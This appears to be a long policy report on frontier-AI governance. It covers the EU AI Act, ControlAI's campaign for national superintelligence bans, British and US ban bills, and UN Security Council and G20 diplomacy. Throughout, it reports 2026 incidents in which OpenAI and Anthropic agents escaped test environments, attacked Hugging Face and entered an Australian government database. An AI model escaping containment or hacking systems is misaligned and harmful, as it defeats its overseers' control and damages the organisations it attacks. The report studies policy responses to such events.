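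Other governments have copied the Act to some extent. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) finds the same product-safety approach in laws in South Korea and Vietnam and in proposals in Canada and Brazil. Lee-Makiyama and Lozano believe that the Act also inspired SB 1047, and that the bill failed partly because its drafters did not allow for differences between Europe and California. But SB 1047 covered only catastrophes, whereas most of the Act concerns everyday uses, so any borrowing was probably limited. According to Stan's *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (2026), Virkkunen said in September that the United States was reaching the same protections through its courts and state laws.

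So far, the Act has probably influenced what developers test and record more than what they build. There is no public evidence that an American company has cancelled a model, or delayed one worldwide, because of the Act. An order from the AI Office to fix how a company contains the models it is testing would be a stronger test of the Act's influence, since the company could hardly make that change for Europe alone.

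### Delays, tariff threats and visa bans

European companies were among the first to ask for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause on both the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission refused at first, but in November it proposed postponing the high-risk rules due in August 2026, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

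The governments and the Parliament agreed in 2026 that the rules for uses such as hiring will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices from August 2028. The same package, known as the AI Omnibus, made the Act stricter in one respect. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists a new ban, from December 2026, on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

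The omnibus did not change the timetable for frontier models. The duties on their developers were already in force and applied to few companies, and most of the leading developers had signed the finished code. Public support for the duties also grew after that summer's escapes, which happened just as the Commission's powers began. Campaigners had more trouble defending the high-risk rules, which would have affected thousands of European businesses.

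American opposition began before enforcement did. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation at a Paris summit in February 2025, and in April the American mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter criticising the draft code. In August Trump threatened tariffs over digital rules in general. In December the US trade representative's office named nine European companies, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions if the EU continued to treat American technology companies unfairly.

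The same month, the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States. One was Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had overseen the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The others ran organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation. Two were from HateAid in Germany, one from the Center for Countering Digital Hate and one from the Global Disinformation Index. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. A judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining or deporting one of the campaigners, Imran Ahmed, who lived legally in the United States.

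None of the five was known for work on frontier AI, and the dispute was about speech. Still, the bans matter to AI safety groups because they make lobbying in Brussels personally risky. A transnational network needs members who can travel, and many AI safety groups have staff and donors in both Europe and the United States. A campaigner who helps the Commission build a case against an American company now has to consider the risk of being barred from the country where most of the leading developers are.

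The EU suspended its aviation charge under similar pressure in 2012. It has not retreated on frontier AI, but it has not yet fined anyone, so Washington has had less reason to retaliate. The Commission has some advantages this time. A Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act cited one of the escapes as a reason for American rules, and the White House has told developers to hire outside auditors. American officials would also find it harder to call a European inquiry into hacking by AI agents an attack on free speech. But a large fine would still take money from an American company, which presidents of both parties have opposed.

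### What the rules cost Europe

Critics say Europe is regulating a technology it barely produces. President Emmanuel Macron made this complaint days after the 2023 compromise, and Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, listed the AI Act among the burdens on European innovation in his 2024 report on competitiveness. Lee-Makiyama and Lozano add that existing law covers most harmful uses, and that a law about one technology soon goes out of date. The threshold is an example of this problem, since developers can now improve a model considerably after its main training run, and a count of operations is a poor guide to what the model can do. The Commission can change the threshold, but it has to keep doing so as the technology changes.

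They also claim that European planners wanted to slow AI down so that their own industry could catch up. But in the negotiations, the governments that tried to weaken the rules were those of France and Germany, which had the most promising developers.

The delayed products are the strongest evidence that the Act has harmed Europe. A European business may lose a little if it gets a tool four months late and a lot if it never gets it, and the losses grow as AI improves faster. For example, attackers may have models that find security flaws while European defenders wait for them. The Act's supporters can fairly answer that privacy and competition law caused most of the known delays, and that Europe was far behind in investment and computing power long before the Act. The Act's duties also apply equally to every developer that sells in Europe, and testing costs little compared with training a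 frontier model. Mistral signed the code even though it had lobbied against the rules.

Supporters also point out that the risks cross borders whether or not Europe has rules. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York and a large office in Paris, and an AI agent that escapes in California can attack a European hospital. Without the Act, European officials would have had to rely on whatever OpenAI and Anthropic chose to tell them.

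The Commission's strongest power, withdrawing a model from the market, is also the one that would hurt Europe most. European companies increasingly depend on a few American models, and the best open alternatives are Chinese and some months behind. Withdrawing a leading model would immediately harm its European customers, who would complain to their governments. Developers know this, so the threat is less credible unless the danger is serious. Fines and orders to improve safety are easier to use, and the planned investigations will probably end in one of those if the Commission finds a breach.

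## The campaign to ban superintelligence, parliament by parliament

The European Commission can take a dangerous model off the European market, but it cannot stop a company from building a more powerful one in California. Some campaigners want laws that ban building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks, because they believe nobody could control it. ControlAI, a London non-profit with fewer than 15 staff, has campaigned for a ban most systematically. It began writing to British politicians in December 2024 and has since used the same method in Canada, Germany and the United States.

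### One method for every parliament

ControlAI calls its strategy the Direct Institutional Plan. The group drafts policies, then tries to meet everyone who could help enact them, starting with legislators. It asks each one to take a public position. In Britain, its staff wrote to politicians they had never met, explained the risk of human extinction in a short briefing and asked them to sign a statement. They then asked signatories to speak in debates, table amendments or introduce bills.

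ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), thinks awareness has to come before policy, because governments will not accept the sacrifices needed to stop superintelligence until they take it as seriously as the threat of nuclear war. Once enough of them do, they could pass national bans and agree on an international one, enforced with the tools governments have used against the spread of nuclear weapons, such as inspections, shared monitoring and sanctions.

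This resembles the multiple boomerang of the Latin American human rights groups, but a single organisation, ControlAI, directs the lobbying in all four countries, so Pallas's worry about accountability applies. The campaign has had some public participation, with more than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States using ControlAI's online tools to send their representatives over 160,000 messages by January 2026.

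The ControlAI statement that British politicians sign calls on the government to keep Labour's 2024 manifesto promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI systems, but does not call for a ban. It cites the Nobel laureates and heads of AI companies who have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and describes superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security.

### The figures for four countries

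ControlAI's most detailed figures appear in an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author. The German figure comes from Miotti.

| Country | What ControlAI reported | Staff | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 125 signatories, after more than 160 meetings | About 3 | 5 May 2026 |
| Canada | 100 lawmakers met in about nine months | 1 | May 2026 |
| Germany | More than 100 lawmakers briefed in Germany and Canada together | 1 | March 2026 |
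| United States | 18 members of Congress briefed, and staff in more than 90 offices | About 1.2 | May 2026 |

Britain is the only country for which ControlAI has reported a large number of signatures. Of the 125 signatories, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. The other 32 belonged to the devolved legislatures, which have no power over national security.

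In Canada the main result was a series of parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. Miotti testified, as did Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has warned about superintelligence for many years. ControlAI has since started a campaign there to prohibit it. Canada hosted the landmine treaty after its foreign minister invited other governments to negotiate, and the hearings fall far short of such an invitation.

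### What the forum assessment could establish

The assessment is not independent of ControlAI. Its writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI also commented on the draft. The writers disclosed all this and asked readers for criticism.

ControlAI's campaign in Britain was among the fastest in recent British politics for its size, according to a comparison of its recruitment with that of eight earlier campaigns. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, took about five and a half years to win the support of 246 parliamentarians. ControlAI reached half that number in 16 months, on a subject that few politicians had heard of.

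The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, while ControlAI had fewer than 50 after 16 months. ControlAI's result may still be the more impressive, because the People's Pledge had a wealthy chairman, a sympathetic press and an issue that voters already knew. But peers are easier to recruit because they never face an election, so counting them together with MPs hides the difference and makes ControlAI look better in this comparison.

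It is reasonable to credit ControlAI with most of the signatures. Of the politicians who met its staff and had not already supported the campaign, nearly half went on to sign. ControlAI estimates that emails from constituents produced only five to ten signatures. The conversion rate from meetings is a poor guide to the rest of Parliament, however, because politicians who accept a meeting about extinction are probably more receptive than those who ignore the request.

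Some later steps also have a documented link to ControlAI. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath thanked the group for its support when he opened a debate on an international moratorium in January 2026, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes the official record. Three weeks earlier, another peer had urged the government to keep superintelligence out of Britain and champion an international ban, which are also ControlAI's two aims (Parallel Parliament).

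The assessment cannot show that signatures change policy, and it acknowledges that much remains to be seen. Nor does it estimate what politicians would have done without ControlAI, when AI was improving quickly and other groups were raising the same fears. Its figures stop in May 2026, before AI agents escaped from OpenAI's and Anthropic's test environments, so any surge since then may reflect those incidents as well as the campaign. The assessment also recommends more funding for ControlAI as one of the most cost-effective ways to reduce extinction risk, a claim that goes well beyond its evidence about how quickly politicians signed a statement.

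Lobbying figures reveal a weakness in ControlAI's strategy. It had recruited backbenchers, but ministers decide which bills the government supports, and the AI industry met them far more often. Official records list at least 530 meetings between British ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one. At the technology department, Google and its AI subsidiary, Google DeepMind, had 37 meetings, more than the 28 for all voices from outside the industry combined.

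### Alex Sobel's bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP from Leeds, has brought ControlAI's proposals to the Commons. In March 2026 he and 11 other MPs tabled an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill. It would have let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* notes that the amendment might have been the first law to define superintelligence, which it described as systems able to "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The Commons had not considered the amendment by early May.

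On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a short slot to make the case for a new law. ControlAI's own draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would define superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

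Nobody can safely test a finished system for that ability, so the draft also covers four "precursor skills" as warning signs: hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. An AI system counts as having one of these skills only if it can use it without meaningful human direction. Ministers would have to set precautions against improving these skills, and suppliers of computing power would have to record who was using it.

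Anyone who intentionally or recklessly worked towards superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, and the court would normally order its model destroyed. The equivalent percentage under the EU's AI Act is 3% for developers of general-purpose models. Inspectors could enter offices and test systems, and the home secretary could stop a project for six months at a time, even if its developer had broken no rules.

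The draft would affect AI that exists today. If a developer's next model were noticeably better at breaking into computers on its own, the law would presume that the company had run a substantial risk of creating superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that the company had ignored that risk or gone ahead unreasonably. Automating AI research would be a separate crime, with the same maximum penalties, if the AI chose methods or designs without human approval at each stage. AI companies already use AI to help build their next models, so the ban could interrupt much of the current work at Google DeepMind, which is based in London.

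The rules are this strict because the campaigners believe superintelligence could arrive soon after AI begins to improve itself. If so, a law that applied only to finished systems would come too late. But the rules also make it much harder to persuade a government that wants AI companies to invest in Britain to support the bill. The draft has smaller defects too, such as a reference to the wrong subsection in its penalty for ignoring the precautions.

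### The letter, the refusal and the missing debate

On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in support of the bill. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians signed. The signatories also asked Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to build a "coalition of the willing" for an international agreement.

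The letter is a better measure of support for a ban than the 125 signatures. Even if everyone who wrote the letter had already signed the milder statement, roughly a quarter of the statement's supporters in Westminster had not joined the call for a ban.

On the day Sobel introduced his bill, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers would not support it but were exploring narrower measures on national security. A day earlier, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had told Parliament about the summer's incidents, one of which involved the government's own AI Security Institute. In that statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), he also cited the institute's finding that the length of hacking tasks AI could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

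One of the letter's signatories, the Conservative peer Zac Goldsmith, asked what the government was doing about an international approach to superintelligence. The reply, published as *Artificial Intelligence* (UK Parliament, 2026), described existing regulators overseeing AI where it is used and national testing institutes cooperating. It did not mention a treaty or a ban. In January a minister had answered Lord Hunt's call for a moratorium by arguing that Britain would be safest as a leader in developing and deploying AI, according to *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026).

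Ministers have since become less dismissive. In a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, Narayan (2026) kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 30 November Burnham read MPs a warning from the AI Security Institute that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Burnham wants other governments to sign a Manchester Compact on human control of AI, which adopts the campaigners' request for G20 diplomacy but not their proposed ban. ControlAI may have made ministers more receptive, but the escapes and the institute's warning would be enough to explain the change.

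Sobel's bill was due for its second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, on 13 November, but the debate did not take place. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists 22 private members' bills for that day, but not Sobel's. The bill was not on Parliament's list for 4 December either.

This often happens to such bills. The Commons sets aside only a few Fridays a year for them, and Ten Minute Rule bills come after those from MPs who won a slot in the annual ballot. MPs usually debate only the first few bills, and after that one shout of "object" is enough to stop a bill, so sponsors often move theirs to a later date. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* says that private members' bills very rarely become law, largely because they lack time and government support.

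A bill like this can still win attention. Six days after the missed date, the Commons was due to hold its first debate in the main chamber on regulating advanced AI. Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, planned to call for binding rules and limits on runaway AI, according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026). Backbench debates like Lake's do not bind the government either.

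### The Sanders–Casar bill

Two weeks after Sobel, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a US bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). The bill would also pause advanced AI. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) quotes the sponsors' slogan, "You hit the brakes".

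Violators of the proposed U.S. ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) compares this with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison suits the campaigners' argument, but inspectors can look for enriched uranium, while no physical substance distinguishes a superintelligent model from an ordinary one.

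Critics have focused on that problem of definition. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argues that by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If so, prosecutors could threaten people with prison for running ordinary products, or courts could narrow the definition until it meant little.

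The criticism is fair as a point about drafting, and it would apply to ControlAI's British text too. Any ban has to describe superintelligence by traits that officials can recognise before it exists, and current models already hack, persuade and write code well. The criticism is weaker as an objection to the policy, because the sponsors do want to halt some of today's work. They could reduce the problem by having a regulator set and update thresholds, as the European Commission does under the AI Act, but that would give officials wide discretion over what counts as a serious crime.

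Pinsent Masons thought in September that the bill was unlikely to win much support because it conflicted with the agenda of the Trump administration and the Republican majority in Congress. The Republicans have since lost that majority, but the president can veto a ban, and the main federal AI bills would regulate frontier development instead of prohibiting it.

It is unclear whether the British bill helped the American one. ControlAI was working with legislators in several countries on similar bans, but *Time* had already reported Sanders's plans when Sobel spoke. The two bills seem to have developed separately from the same campaign's arguments and the same summer's incidents, and neither sponsor needed a foreign ally to get started.

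### A public statement and a broken pledge

Other groups have sought a ban by building public support or by shaming companies. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. More than 100,000 people signed within days.

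The statement's conditions make it easier to support than a permanent ban, since someone who hopes for safe superintelligence one day can still sign. They do not specify who would decide whether scientists agree or the public consents. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, but they did not sign this one, which called for a prohibition that would have stopped their companies' main project.

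PauseAI, a volunteer protest movement founded in the Netherlands in 2023, used Google's own promise against it. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google and other developers promised to assess the risks of their frontier models, be open about how they did so, and explain the role of outsiders such as governments. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual safety report, then published a short one about three weeks later.

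That June, PauseAI members held a mock trial of Google DeepMind outside its London office. In August the group published an open letter, signed by 60 British parliamentarians, which accused Google of breaking its pledge. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model. It confirmed to *Time* that the British AI Security Institute had received the model only after its release.

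This was accountability politics, the tactic that Soviet dissidents used after the Helsinki Accords. PauseAI's demand was more modest than a ban, and politicians could support it without deciding whether superintelligence was possible. The campaign could also put pressure on Google DeepMind, because the company's leaders work in London and value their access to British ministers.

The Seoul text set no deadline for publishing test results, so Google could argue that a late report still met its commitment. This limited what PauseAI could prove. Google did publish a safety report on its next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, in the month of its release. But by then the EU's duties on frontier developers had taken effect and California had passed SB 53, so PauseAI can claim only part of the credit. Those laws turned similar promises into obligations with deadlines, which gives campaigners something firmer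 to cite next time.

### How much leverage these parliaments have

Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, has argued against the idea behind much of this work. He argues that countries without leading AI companies have little leverage over countries that have them, so winning them over to global governance achieves little. He thinks safety advocates should appeal to these countries' national interests instead. For example, a government might protect its hospitals and power grid against AI agents whether or not other countries sign a treaty.

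The record of other campaigns mostly supports him. Majorities at the UN did not change American or Russian policy on autonomous weapons, and American threats helped to delay a shipping charge that most governments had favoured. A Canadian or German ban would have almost no effect on the companies closest to superintelligence, and a government that pushed harder would invite retaliation. Canada, where ControlAI is campaigning for a prohibition, sells most of its exports to the United States.

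Miotti's published case predates much of the current debate and does not answer Leicht directly. He argues that middle powers belong in a coalition because superintelligence would threaten them as much as it would threaten the superpowers, and that the coalition could use inspections and sanctions. The shared threat gives these governments a motive but not the means, because sanctions hurt most when the country imposing them has the larger economy. The campaign against nuclear proliferation had the support of both the United States and the Soviet Union.

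Campaigners also appeal to national interests more than Leicht's contrast suggests. Introducing his bill, Sobel told the Commons that "we need to take back control", and compared superintelligence to a rogue power inside Britain's data centres. He argued in *PoliticsHome* that the threat would grow the longer international talks were delayed. But under ControlAI's draft, work carried out wholly abroad would not be an offence. The offences would make Britain no safer from a system built in San Francisco, so the draft would also oblige ministers to seek a worldwide ban.

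Britain has some leverage, unlike most countries without a leading AI company of their own. Google DeepMind does much of its research there, and the AI Security Institute tests frontier models from several developers. A ban would put DeepMind's research in Britain at risk, because Google could move the affected teams to California, beyond the reach of British law. Rules short of a ban would give Google less reason to move them.

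Countries outside the United States may have more leverage through the supply of advanced chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the German company Zeiss supplies their optics. The largest chipmakers are in Taiwan and South Korea. These countries could slow AI development if they acted together, though the United States already presses several of them to restrict sales to China and would strongly resist limits on its own companies. ControlAI plans to work in all the G7 countries, which include Germany and Japan but not the Netherlands, Taiwan or South Korea.

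The plan is strongest in the United States, where legislators can bind the leading companies directly. Support in other parliaments could help answer the fear that a ban would only let rivals get ahead. The rival American legislators worry about most is China, whose legislature does not act independently of the Communist Party. Briefing its members one by one and asking them to sign a statement would not work, so the campaign would depend on other governments to negotiate with Beijing.

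Sobel's March amendment fits Leicht's advice better than Sobel's September bill does. A power to shut down British data centres in an emergency would protect the country even if every other government refused to cooperate, and it resembles the narrower national security measures that ministers said they were exploring. ControlAI helped write both the amendment and the bill.

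## Frontier AI at the United Nations and the G20

The worldwide ban that Sobel's supporters want would need a forum where governments could agree to it. Governments have discussed frontier AI at four special summits since 2023, and in the UN, the G7 and the G20, but have not adopted a binding rule. The Council of Europe opened the first AI treaty for signature in 2024, but it concerns human rights and lets each government decide how to apply it to private companies.

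### How safety lost its place at the summits

The British government held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in declaring that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States founded institutes to test models, and Yoshua Bengio began leading a regular scientific report on the risks. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies made promises about testing that PauseAI later accused Google of breaking.

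France called the next summit, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit and used it to attract investment. The United States and Britain refused to sign its closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Britain thought the text too vague on global governance and too weak on national security. India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 concentrated on wider access to the technology. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed the move away from safety in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). But he suspected the change was mostly cosmetic, because forums such as the UN's still had "a general atmosphere of fear".

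The AI summits have no charter or permanent staff. Each host picks the name, the guests and the agenda, so campaigners who persuade one host have to start again with the next. France wanted data centres, and India wanted affordable AI for poorer countries. The American government stopped pressing for safety in January 2025.

At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies to lunch with the leaders. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leaders agreed on measures to protect children online. Their texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's voluntary scheme for developers to report how they manage risk.

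### The call for red lines

In September 2025 more than 200 public figures and 70 organisations published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which AI behaviours and uses to prohibit and how to enforce the bans. The Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace laureate, announced the call at the UN General Assembly. Possible red lines included letting AI control nuclear weapons and building systems that copy themselves without permission.

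The organisers left governments to choose the limits, which made it easier to collect signatures but gave diplomats no text to accept or reject. The landmine campaign, by contrast, had one demand that anyone could repeat. The organisers copied Canada's idea of setting a date before there was a treaty, but in 1996 Canada's foreign minister set the date and offered to host the signing. No government made a similar offer for red lines. In early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, there was no agreement.

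The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, already gave some support to one of the suggested limits. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a political statement with no inspections, and it did not require either side to give up anything it wanted to do.

### The UN's scientific panel and global dialogue

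In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue open to all 193 member states. The following February it appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Bengio and Ressa became the panel's co-chairs.

The dialogue held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with governments, companies, academics and campaigners taking part. The consultations beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most of the others put safety first. This difference also helps to explain the summits, because a government whose country has few computers and no AI company may reasonably worry more about missing the benefits of AI than about losing control of a model.

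The panel's preliminary report, the session's main product, found that the length of software tasks AI agents could complete was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. It warned that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

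The AI panel's caution makes campaigners' work harder. Urgenda won its case using a figure from the UN's climate scientists. The AI panel has not offered a comparable figure, such as a level of risk or capability at which development should stop, so nobody can yet hold a government to such a limit.

Tanner and colleagues describe a meeting where experts were moderately pleased with the Geneva session, though some found the discussion abstract. The United States sent a White House adviser, who talked about growth and AI adoption. The panel has a three-year mandate, but the General Assembly has authorised only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027. OpenAI's models began attacking Hugging Face two days after the Geneva session closed.

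### Company leaders before the Security Council

The escapes prompted more than 1,100 employees of AI companies to publish an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July. They asked the American government to back an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. The Google employees who opposed Project Maven in 2018 had taken their demand to their employer, but the 2026 signatories went to the government, presumably because a company that slowed down alone would expect its rivals to overtake it.

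AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's main debate in September, compared with five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

France held the presidency of the Security Council that month and called a meeting for 23 September. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026), the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, says he summoned the companies' leaders because their models had acted outside the limits their designers set, and that it would be naive to think governments knew about every incident. The meeting was the Council's first specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI, according to the research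 group Security Council Report, cited in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Four guests spoke. Sam Altman of OpenAI attended in person, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face appeared by video. The fourth, Yoshua Bengio, called for the most extensive measures. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he argues that developers should have to prove to independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy. He wants governments to license frontier AI as they do medicines and aircraft, require developers to carry liability insurance, and agree on what counts as an AI incident.

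Altman asked for common standards for measuring what models can do, a fast system for reporting incidents, and secure channels for warning governments about newly found weaknesses. He argued that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted shared tests for misuse and loss of control, and ways for states to check one another's models and commitments.

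Delangue, whose company had been the victim in July, wanted developers to publish complete records of what their agents do. He worried more about a few companies and countries having powerful AI than about the technology itself, and he objected to science-fiction imagery and fear as a basis for policy, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

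The five permanent members disagreed about what to do next. Barrot wanted states to write rules together within the UN. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Council he agreed with the companies that preventing disaster could not be left to them. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes Kratsios's reply that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" development or to create a new global structure. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that President Trump also rejected global control.

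China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported cooperation but warned against exclusive technology blocs and urged countries to promote open-source models, which many Chinese companies release. According to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), Russia's deputy ambassador accepted that humans must control AI, but wanted each state to decide on its own controls and governments to conduct any international dialogue by consensus. Russia took much the same position in the talks on autonomous weapons.

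The meeting was a briefing, with no resolution to vote on. The American position was milder than it had been a year earlier, when South Korea chaired a three-hour debate, recorded in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). At the time, Kratsios said his government would "totally reject" efforts at centralised control, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He also called existential risk an "ideological fixation", as CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports. In 2026 he argued that the danger did not justify global rules, rather than denying the danger.

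Washington accepts some cooperation. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, is sceptical of international governing bodies but open to working with other countries on particular security threats. The Center on International Cooperation also lists a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents among that week's developments.

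### When the companies ask for rules

Keck and Sikkink's pattern begins with a group that cannot get a hearing from its own government, but Altman and Amodei can get one. Anthropic had a draft bill circulating in Congress within weeks of the meeting, and OpenAI's president had helped pay for the industry's largest election fund. The rules would also bind Altman and Amodei, so a campaign that includes them would be targeting some of its own members.

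Each company says it fears that if it slows down alone, a less careful rival will take the lead, so only a rule that binds everyone can help. Bengio rejected this argument in front of them. He told the Council that the companies had said they would slow down if they could, and added, "They can." He wanted licences because he did not expect them to slow down.

Critics suspect that the leaders' warnings serve their companies. Licensing raises the same worry about regulatory capture that Sacks voiced about Amodei's plan, and standards based on the leading companies' methods would favor those companies. Warnings about AI's dangerous power also advertise the companies' products as powerful. Appealing to a body in which the United States has a veto doesn't commit anyone to anything. Delangue's preference for open models also suits Hugging Face, a site for sharing them.

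The suspicion of marketing is the weakest of these points, because the July attack happened and the victim confirmed it. The others are harder to dismiss. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 when it was close to becoming law, and Anthropic's October draft would have displaced state laws the company had once defended. The companies have generally been more willing to support disclosure and testing than to let an outsider stop a model, though Amodei's November plan is an exception. The criticism applies less to the employees than to their employers, though many employees own shares.

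Self-interested support can still help to produce a good treaty. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, backed international limits after years of resisting American ones. It was well placed to sell substitutes, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 still worked. But the American government was already pushing for that treaty, so DuPont's reversal removed an obstacle at home. When the leaders of AI companies went to the UN, the obstacle in Washington remained.

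### The Manchester Compact

Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. Miliband told the Security Council that Britain would put control of AI at the centre of the discussions and seek a single set of global standards. On 30 November Andy Burnham named the plan the Manchester Compact. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

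The Compact has the same forum as the agreement on superintelligence that more than 70 parliamentarians had asked Burnham to seek. It shares a concern about human control with ControlAI's proposed treaty but, unlike the treaty, would let development continue. Burnham has also described the Compact in terms of principles, which do not bind governments as a treaty would.

Principles of this kind are easy to accept. Members of the weapons convention agreed in 2019 that humans remain responsible for autonomous weapons, but they still have no treaty on them. Supporters of the Compact can reply that PauseAI was able to accuse Google of breaking the Seoul promises even though they were voluntary. Even without a ban, the Compact could help campaigners a lot if it defined a reportable incident and set the deadline for safety reports that the Seoul text lacked.

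Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. The plan lets the government cite negotiations abroad as a reason to delay the bill, and those negotiations depend on an American administration that has rejected global rules two years running.

### What each forum can decide

A campaign that chooses among these forums has to consider who can block a decision and whom the decision would bind.

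| Forum | Who takes part | How it decides | Whom it can bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | 15 states | Nine votes, with a veto for each permanent member | All UN members |
| UN General Assembly | 193 states | Majority, or two-thirds on important questions | Nobody, but it can open treaty talks |
| UN global dialogue | 193 states, companies and campaigners | Discussion | Nobody |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Consensus | Nobody |
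| G7 and AI summits | Members, or the host's guests | Each government chooses whether to sign | Nobody |
| Separate treaty conference | Governments that accept the invitation | Rules the participants adopt, often two-thirds | States that ratify |

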